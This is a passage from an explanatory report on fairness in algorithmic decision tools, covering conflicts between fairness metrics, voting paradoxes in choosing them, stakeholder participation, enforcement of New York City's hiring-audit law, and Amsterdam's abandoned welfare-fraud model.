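| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The developers could adjust the tool until both groups had a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 20%. In group B, it would then label 160 non-reoffenders and 160 reoffenders high-risk, so precision in that group would fall to 50%. A judge who saw the same label on a defendant from each group would not know that it was much less reliable for the one in group B.

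The Florida data that Chouldechova analysed had base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Such data usually record arrests or charges, not crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded gap will be larger than the real one. The formula applies to whatever the tool's designers count as reoffending, so it cannot correct for any such bias.

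*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing between the measures according to what happens to people afterwards. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal miss rates may matter most. For detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, equal false-positive rates are the better choice. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a score that means the same thing for all of them. This advice is sensible but does not settle the question for parole, where prisoners fear false positives and victims fear misses.

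#### How far the conflict can be reduced

The conflict is less severe if people accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that slightly relaxing the criteria lets many models satisfy several of them at once. With the same precision and miss rate as in the table, base rates of 50% and 45% would give false-positive rates of 20% and about 16%, and an auditor who allowed a gap of five percentage points would pass the tool. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap would be 15 points and the tool would fail.

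The proof also covers only yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that it need not extend to predictions of a quantity, such as income, although similar trade-offs reappear under some conditions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that base rates are not fixed, because people respond to the rules used to judge them. It proves that a designer can sometimes choose a rule that satisfies both sides' criteria. That could help someone designing a new policy, but an auditor has to judge a tool by the people it has already labelled.

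### Voting on the metric

If the criteria cannot all hold, the people concerned could vote on which to use. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible metrics for a parole tool:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | Equal false-positive rates | Equal precision | Equal miss rates |
| Victims' families | Equal miss rates | Equal false-positive rates | Equal precision |
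| Prison staff | Equal precision | Equal miss rates | Equal false-positive rates |

Prisoners and families prefer equal false-positive rates to equal precision, prisoners and staff prefer equal precision to equal miss rates, and families and staff prefer equal miss rates to equal false-positive rates. Each group's ranking is consistent, but a majority vote cannot settle on one criterion because each loses to another by two groups to one.

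The chair of such a meeting could get any of the three results by choosing which pair to vote on first. If the first vote is between false-positive rates and precision, false-positive rates win and then lose to miss rates. If it is between precision and miss rates, precision wins and then loses to false-positive rates. If it is between miss rates and false-positive rates, miss rates win and then lose to precision.

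The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In the twentieth century the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
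- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda count, which awards points by rank, avoids circles but breaks the last condition. In the parole example, it would give all three metrics the same number of points. The same theory applies to AI training methods that combine ratings from many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that some of these methods violate reasonable conditions for combining preferences.

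These problems occur in real evaluations. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters that ranked language models on a test with 57 subjects, and found majority circles in 51 of them. When the researchers awarded points by rank instead, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. They searched many sets of metrics for circles, so the result in 51 subjects shows that circles are easy to find, but not that most votes produce one. In 41% of the combinations of models and metrics they tested, the rankings had a structure that rules out circles in every subject. Nobody appears to have measured how often circles arise when groups of people rank metrics.

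When people disagree only about a number, their preferences often have a structure that rules out voting cycles, in which every option loses to some other option by majority vote. If each resident has a preferred limit on close passes and likes other limits less the further they are from it, the middle resident's limit beats every alternative in a majority vote. Voting is therefore safer for setting a threshold than for choosing a metric.

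### What each rule does to a small minority

Suppose a city is choosing between two delivery robots, and 4% of the people they pass use a wheelchair or a cane. Robot A passes too close to 10% of wheelchair and cane users and 1% of everyone else. Robot B passes too close to 1.8% of each group. The city's limit is 2%.

| Rule | Robot chosen | Effect on wheelchair and cane users |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's results | A, with 1.36% against 1.8% | Their close passes hardly change the figure |
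| Majority vote | A, if people vote for the robot that is safer for them | The other 96% outvote them |
| Every group must pass | B | The limit protects them |
| Protect the worst-off group | B, with 1.8% against 10% | Their result decides |
| Deliberation | Either | They depend on attending and persuading others |
| Report each group separately | Neither | Everyone can see the 10%, but nobody has to act on it |

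#### Averaging and voting

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) makes the best case for a weighted average. Kinney uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that someone who cares about both accuracy and fairness should convert each metric into a measure of value and add up the weighted results. The theorem does not supply the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral argument. It also describes one evaluator who cares about several things, so it does not settle whose weights to use when prisoners and prison staff disagree.

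Averaging people's priorities is one way to settle conflicts between them, but it comes at the minority's expense. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed this for driverless cars, using choices by 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine experiment. The method represents each person's priorities as an arrow and uses the average arrow to decide every case. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed what happens when a population has a majority and a minority, each with uniform views. A minority of 20% gets its way in less than 20% of the cases on which the groups disagree, and its share falls as their priorities diverge. The share is about 16% when the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and only 6% when they are 150 degrees apart, pointing in nearly opposite directions.

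The result is worse if people exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such exaggeration reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every disputed case. Using the median of each priority instead removes the reason to exaggerate, but then the majority always wins even if everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and adopting her priorities would give the minority exactly its share. Few people would accept a lottery for a decision this important, but a city that audits its robots every year could let a different group choose an extra metric each time.

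Real groups do not have uniform views, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The voting method also makes some difference. According to *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), methods that compare options in pairs by majority vote favour the majority's choice, while the Borda count tends to give minority aims a better chance.

#### Minimum standards and the worst-off

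Requiring every group to pass protects a minority of any size, if the auditor has enough data to measure that minority's results. It can also make approval impossible. If robot B's rate were 2.1%, the city would have to reject both robots or raise its limit. Adding fairness metrics can also rule out every useful system. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) examines checklists of any finite length. It shows that, when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves a tool with nothing to predict from.

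A rule that protects the worst-off group always produces a choice, but that choice can leave everyone else much worse off. The rule would rank a robot that passed too close to 9.9% of everybody above robot A, even though this would make 96% of people almost ten times worse off and reduce the rate for the remaining 4% by only a tenth of a percentage point. Few people would defend that choice, so the rule works best with a limit on how much others must give up.

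#### Deliberation

*EARN Fairness* (2024) offers a rare look at ordinary people negotiating over metrics. Eighteen people with no AI background each ranked existing fairness metrics for the German credit data. The researchers then put people with different preferences together in three teams and asked each team for a unanimous decision:

- The first team voted by majority and agreed to drop the least popular metrics. It then split three to three over the last two.
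- Members of the second team explained their choices in turn, and nobody changed their mind. They would accept only unanimous votes, so voting failed too.
- In the third team, which had five members because one did not attend, two people dominated the debate. The others accepted one side's argument about what should come first.

All three teams ended up combining metrics. They wanted equal approval rates among people who were alike in a relevant way, such as having the same kind of job, and each person's result to stay the same if only their gender or age changed. They differed over which requirement came first.

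This suggests that people can reach an agreement that no vote would have produced. But combining metrics was easy in this study because all the participants were potential borrowers, and no lender was there to object to the cost of meeting both requirements. The first team's method also shows how a minority can lose in a friendly discussion, since a metric that mattered greatly to one member could be dropped in an early round for lack of votes.

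#### Reporting results separately

An auditor can publish every metric for every group instead of combining the results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics because a study that gives only one can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. Separate reporting prevents a small group's results from being outweighed in a combined score and gives that group evidence to use elsewhere. But it also leaves the decision to whoever buys the system, who may look only at the figure that suits them.

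### Who is in the room

The result of any method of combining views depends on whose views it includes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists who should give input and what they should be asked among the questions to settle, along with the voting rule. In the parole example, adding a second victims' organisation could break the circle in the families' favour without anyone changing their mind.

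Cities in the United States have tried several ways of deciding who sits on boards that advise the police. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) describe some of them in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a survey of US and EU laws. Phoenix has boards for twelve demographic groups, and San Francisco has them for its police districts. Oakland's rules for its privacy commission emphasise legal and technical expertise but reserve at least six of nine seats for residents. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe has proposed choosing members much as courts choose juries.

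Each method leaves someone out. A district board may have no disabled member, and a demographic board relies on one person to speak for everyone of the same background. A random draw is hard to manipulate, but a group that makes up 4% of the population has a 61% chance of getting no seat on a panel of twelve. Organisations that already have a community's trust are often the practical choice, as Eticas found with prisoners and Roma neighbourhoods. But their leaders may be better off than their members, and Kaminski and Malgieri warn against relying only on a group's most privileged members.

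It also matters who chooses a community's representatives. Most of the laws in the survey never define community representation, so the company or agency under scrutiny can often decide for itself. Colorado is an exception because it defines "disproportionately impacted" communities, partly through census figures, such as neighbourhoods where more than 40% of households have low incomes. This limits an agency's freedom to pick people who are likely to agree with it, but it also means that officials, rather than the communities, draw the boundaries.

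### Arnstein's ladder

People who take part may still have no say in the result. In 1969 the American urban planner Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder with eight rungs in three groups. The examples here apply the ladder to the delivery robot.

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No participation | Manipulation, therapy | The city invites residents to a demonstration meant to win them over |
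| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Residents fill in a survey, or get two seats on a panel that the city can ignore |
| Power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Residents and the city must agree on the limit, or residents set it themselves |

*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. The post adds that even communities with substantial power can lose it after launch, if whoever built or commissioned the system regains control of updates. Its author is working with partners in Malawi on what the post calls an early experiment, a crisis-reporting service in which community councils would oversee data,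 updates and deployment. Meetings, travel and translation there cost more than a typical AI development budget.

A higher rung on the ladder is not always better, because the ladder measures how much power participants have, not whether they are the right people to have it. A residents' committee with complete control over the robot's limit, for example, could set it for its own street and ignore everyone else's.

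### What the law provides

Kaminski and Malgieri's survey covers laws, drafts and guidance. Most of it fits a few models:

| Model | Example | What affected people can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Oakland's commission on surveillance technology | Give advice | The city |
| Consultation during an impact assessment | The EU's data protection law | Give their views, perhaps only in a survey | The organisation using the data |
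| Public meetings | Washington's and Colorado's laws on facial recognition by state agencies | Comment, and attend at least three meetings | The agency |
| Consult or explain | A 2023 draft of California's privacy rules | Take part if a business invites them | The business, which must give reasons if it invites nobody |
| Seat on a policy body | Colorado's task force on facial recognition | Have one member speak for them | The state |
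| Collective complaint | The EU's data protection law | Have a nonprofit complain or seek compensation for them | A regulator or court |

In every model but the last, the final decision belongs to the body that wants to use the system or to the government above it. Participation is usually voluntary, as in the EU's recital on rights assessments, and provisions for it tend to get weaker in later drafts. The version of the Californian rules proposed in November 2024 said only that a business "may" involve outsiders. Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that requires a company or agency to adopt participants' recommendations, and none that explicitly funds the training and expert help participants would need.

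A collective complaint works differently because it rests on a legal right. The complainants do not need the company's agreement, and a court can order a remedy. But the complaint comes only after the system has processed their data, and it can enforce only criteria already in the law. Kaminski and Malgieri want to extend this approach by giving groups a right to contest an AI system.

### Participation as a cover for decisions already made

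Critics argue that weak participation can be worse than none. Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, calls it "participation-washing" when companies and governments hold consultations, keep full control of the outcome and cite the consultations as evidence of oversight. Organisers count how many people they consulted and seldom report what changed as a result. Van Geuns wants public boards with a veto, and audits that can force an organisation to withdraw a system.

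The essay gives no worked example. The review of 80 projects partly supports its argument, but shows only that participants lacked formal power, and people without formal power sometimes persuade decision-makers. There are clearer examples of advice failing to persuade. Amsterdam, for instance, tested welfare software that a council representing benefit recipients had opposed. Kaminski and Malgieri add a practical worry that people who see their advice ignored will stop giving it, leaving consultations to those paid to attend.

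If a consultation leaves the metrics, thresholds and launch date unchanged, the organiser should be able to explain why it rejected each objection. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a US Congress bill that did not pass, would have required companies to record which recommendations they had rejected and why.

### The case for elected bodies

A veto for affected groups has its own legitimacy problem. When criteria conflict, one group's gain is often another's loss, and an organisation that represents prisoners has no obligation to victims. Nor can voters remove a campaign group that strikes the balance badly, as they can a council. Better-funded groups may also crowd out weaker ones, as Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge, though they favour stronger participation rights. An affected community can easily be a commercial interest too, like Barcelona's taxi association, which wanted an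 audit of its competitors.

Arrow's theorem weakens one version of this argument. Elections and council votes combine preferences too, and the political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that the idea of government by the will of the people makes no sense. Others reply that no procedure should have to meet all of Arrow's conditions. Even on Riker's view, voters can dismiss a government, so elected bodies can still claim to be accountable, though not to have discovered what the public wants.

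A more serious weakness is that the people most exposed to a system may have no vote, or too few votes to matter. Asylum seekers and children cannot vote out the officials who use software on them, and wheelchair users are a small minority in every district. Elected bodies also leave much of the work to others, as New York's council did when it let a city agency decide how to calculate the impact ratio.

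Seattle divides the task between its elected council and a working group. City departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The working group has seven members, at least five from organisations that defend heavily surveilled communities, and it writes an assessment of how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties. The group cannot block a purchase, but the council must receive its objections before deciding.

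The same division would suit audits. If wheelchair users add blocked kerbs to the list of things an auditor measures, this mainly adds a little work, so there is little reason to require them to win a vote first. A limit on blocked kerbs that would take the robots off narrow streets also affects couriers, shopkeepers and people who cannot leave home to shop, so whoever sets it needs to be accountable to all of these groups.

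## What happens after an audit: publication, enforcement and refusal

Even a well-chosen limit on blocked kerbs protects nobody if the robot's operator can exceed it and keep operating. An audit changes something only if someone publishes the result, enforces it or decides not to use the system. New York's hiring law offers the best evidence on how often this happens, because researchers have searched for the audits it requires and a state watchdog has examined how the city enforces it.

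### Searching for New York's audits

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search for audits by 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a job seeker might. They recorded anything that might be a bias audit or a notice telling candidates about the software. The researchers then checked each find and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

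| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students often spent their full half hour without finding either, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit.

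The 5% figure for employers who published an audit may be too high. The researchers had found audits from 14 employers in a pilot search and added those employers to the list before drawing the sample. The list had 511 names, so a random draw of 391 would keep about 11 of the 14. Many of the 18 audits may therefore have come from employers who were on the list because they had published one. The count of notices could be too low, since the students didn't apply for jobs and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

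### Why a missing audit doesn't prove lawbreaking

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use identical software and correctly reach different answers about whether they need an audit. Nobody outside the company can check the answer, so a missing audit could mean that the employer

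- doesn't use such a tool
- doesn't know about the law
- has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is not covered
- is still looking for an auditor
- has an audit but is keeping it private to reduce its legal risk
- has sent its notices to candidates by email or post
- has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers who have complied but not those who have broken the law. The search would have found the same 18 audits among the 391 employers whether only those 18 used a covered tool, which would mean full compliance, or 200 did, which would mean 9% compliance.

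Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used hiring software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York. Another employer in the study published an audit beneath a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

### The cost of publishing a bad result

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can report a low one without violating the law. But the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue, or prompt a federal investigation. Nearly all the ratios in the Cornell study were above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suspect that some employers were hiding worse ones. In interviews for the companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then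 declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

Selective publication could badly distort the public's view of audit results. Suppose 40 employers commission audits, and half of the audits contain a low ratio. If 16 of the 20 employers with good results publish them, and only 2 of the other 20 do, the public will see 18 audits, 89% of them favourable. In a later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so hiding poor results is far from universal.

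The penalties give employers a reason not to publish their audit results if they don't expect the city to catch them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. If the chance of paying that is 1%, the expected cost is $5,475. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first federal case over algorithmic hiring bias. If publishing a low ratio adds two percentage points to an employer's chance of a settlement that size, the expected cost of publishing is $7,300, so not publishing is cheaper. If the chance of the fine rises to 5%, the expected cost of not publishing rises to $27,375. More inspections could therefore change an employer's decision without raising the fine.

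### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city department that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had no effective system of enforcement.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and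 methods, and public posting. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations, and one company could account for several.

The department had taken the 32 names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so it could find faults in those audits but could not identify companies that had hidden an audit or never commissioned one.

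That left complaints as the main way to find such companies. In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). One likely reason is that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would not help applicants who don't know that software has assessed them.

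Mayuga also testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. The department planned to continue an "education-first approach". The city's technology office had agreed to help with technical questions, but the Comptroller found that the department seldom used this help.

Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department could at least inspect public web pages without a complaint, as it had done for the 32 companies, but this would not have been enough to identify employers that used a covered tool without disclosing it.

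The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included training staff, tracking complaints, consulting the technology office and monitoring whether companies renew their audits each year. It would not research why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not fully investigate the 17 potential violations, though it might review some of them. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations accepted, because an employer who publishes nothing could still go unnoticed.

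### What the city has done since

The department has since become much more active, though mostly in other areas. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the first cases under him, including a lawsuit over delivery workers' pay and a judgment of more than $3 million against an employment agency that charged illegal fees. None of the cases it lists up to April 2026 was about hiring software.

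By November the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advised companies to list the automated tools they use for employment decisions. Levine's AI strategy also emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). The department's web page on the hiring law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now lists the three failures people can report and links to an online form.

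It is less clear how many of the promised changes the department has made. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers that compliance could tighten quickly "if" the city carried out the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office within the department, with its own complaints portal. The bill would make it easier to complain, but applicants would still need to know that an employer had used an automated tool.

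### What auditors can test with different access

An enforcer who finds an audit still needs to know what the auditor could see. Most New York employers lease their software, and the city regulates the employers but not vendors based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the training data or the model's workings, as Wright and colleagues point out.

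An auditor may have access to a system's outputs, to data about the people it has judged, or to its internals. Each allows her to test different criteria. For a lender's credit model, they might look like this:

| Access | What the auditor sees | A criterion she can test | A criterion she cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers to applications she invents | The answer stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes | The lender approves real men and women at similar rates |
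| Data | Records of real applicants, decisions and repayments | Approval rates are similar for men and women | The model gives no weight to gender |
| Internals | The code, the model's weights and its training data | The model gives no weight to gender | Loan officers think for themselves instead of following the score |

More technical access does not replace other kinds of access. Someone who has read all the code may still not know who applied for a loan or what happened to them. The last criterion in the table requires interviews or observation, which a prisoners' organisation may be better placed to conduct than a programmer.

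Some findings are also weaker when an auditor can only test a system from outside. Suppose she submits 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in gender, and the model gives the same answer to both in every pair. Some doubt remains, as it did after the dressing robot's 300 successful tests, because she can be 95% confident only that gender changes the answer in fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs. With access to the model's internals, she could look up the weight for gender.

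Community auditors often have to work from outside because they have no contract with the company and no legal power to inspect its systems. They can test a public website, collect screenshots or pool the personal data that members request. They usually cannot test software that a prison or welfare office runs on its own computers, because the public cannot enter test cases into it. Eticas therefore had to judge the Catalan prison tool from old records, while a firm with the justice ministry's data could examine more recent predictions. Similarly, a community that wants a bank to ignore gender may be unable to check whether it does, even if the criterion is measurable.

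Lawmakers could give community auditors a right to submit test cases or to see data with names removed. Giving everyone full access to a system's internals is harder to justify, since it could expose trade secrets and personal information. An accredited auditor could examine the internals on the community's behalf and answer its questions, but the community would then have to trust the auditor.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

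Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually good access to a system it had tried to make fair. The city shared versions of the model and data on how it assessed real applicants, and MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw then published an investigation of the system in June 2025.

Smart Check was meant to help decide which welfare applications to investigate further for possible fraud or error. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city chose a kind of model that let staff inspect how it produced its results, and left out nationality, gender and age.

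Even with them left out, the first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others when the city tested it on past cases. The developers then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted as the model learned. In new tests, the difference between the groups was much smaller.

The city then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, and the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. A correction based on past cases may fail when new applicants differ from past ones. Chance may also have played a part. Eight independent comparisons between groups that are treated alike, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

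Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates, had objected to the plan before the pilot. Its members worried about discrimination, but they also opposed using an algorithm to look for wrongdoing among people asking for help. The city ran the pilot anyway. After seeing the results, it dropped Smart Check and went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate.

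The fairness tests influenced the decision. They gave officials a reason to stop after several years of work, and the pilot revealed a problem that tests on old data had missed. The case is much weaker evidence that the council's objection affected the decision. The city had already overruled the council once, and officials would probably have continued if the pilot had shown equal error rates and better predictions.

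### When the criterion is not to use the system

Part of the Participation Council's position was that the city should not use this kind of system at all, a criterion that no metric expresses. People may hold that view because of the system's results or regardless of them, and an auditor can find out which by asking whether perfect results would change their minds.

Some people who object to a system would accept it if it worked better than the alternative. An auditor can test their objection only by testing the alternative too. If software wrongly flags 8% of honest applicants, that is a good reason to reject it if caseworkers wrongly flag 5%, but a poor one if they wrongly flag 12%. New York's law does not require this comparison. Wright and colleagues note that a job seeker who avoids the software knows nothing about the biases of the human who might assess her instead.

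Others would still object if the system made no mistakes, because they think a welfare office should not treat everyone who applies as a possible fraudster. An audit that reports only error rates leaves out their objection, and officials may then cite its good results as a reason to go ahead. This is the best argument for asking whether to use a system before choosing any metrics. Asking at that point also wastes the least work, as Kim and colleagues' study of the unwanted tagging tool suggests.

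The argument does not give every objector a veto. If the software is rejected, caseworkers will still look for welfare fraud, and they may be biased too. An elected council can take this into account, but it should have to answer the objection itself rather than reply that the error rates are equal.

An audit can support a decision not to deploy a system by reporting "do not deploy" as a possible finding, along with the reasons and who holds them. The York assurance template partly does this, because it can lead to a decision not to deploy. But it works from lists of harms and benefits, so an objection to the system's purpose would have to count as a harm.

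Individuals can sometimes refuse to be assessed by an automated system, but this does little if they have no alternative. New York employers must tell candidates how to request another selection process, but they do not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant. For many people, refusing the software means not applying for the job. The employer that stopped using such tools for its New York jobs had much more effect, because its decision covered every applicant.

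### What makes a finding bind

A public register would be the simplest improvement to New York's law. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers send audits in a consistent format to a single repository. Researchers would no longer need 155 students to find the audits, and employers could not quietly take down bad results. But a register of audits alone would omit any employer that decided the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues therefore also want the law to cover any system that assigns job seekers a simplified score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it carries. A register of tools, including those without an audit, would then show inspectors which ones to investigate.

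Deadlines have a similar weakness. New York's audits must be less than a year old, but the Comptroller found that the department did not routinely check their dates. A register could flag overdue audits automatically. The law also does not require employers to fix a biased tool, so it sets no deadline for doing so. An employer could report the same low ratio every year and still comply.

Better evidence on enforcement comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors (Duflo et al., 2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.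 Gujarat also had legal pollution limits, so an accurate reading could reveal a violation, whereas New York City's law sets no minimum impact ratio for employers to violate. Adding a minimum would also give employers more reason to hide or manipulate their results.

The right to reply has a more modest effect. The Cornell researchers invited employers to correct their findings and received two audits that the students had missed. The city's formal reply to the Comptroller put its refusals on record, so anyone can now ask about them. People affected by a system rarely have a right to a reasoned answer when they object to it. Amsterdam's welfare recipients, for example, had to rely on the city's willingness to listen.

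Follow-up can show whether promises lead to action, but it cannot enforce them. In 2023 the Comptroller made separate recommendations about how New York's own agencies use AI. By August 2026 the city had only partly carried them out, according to a later check reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026).
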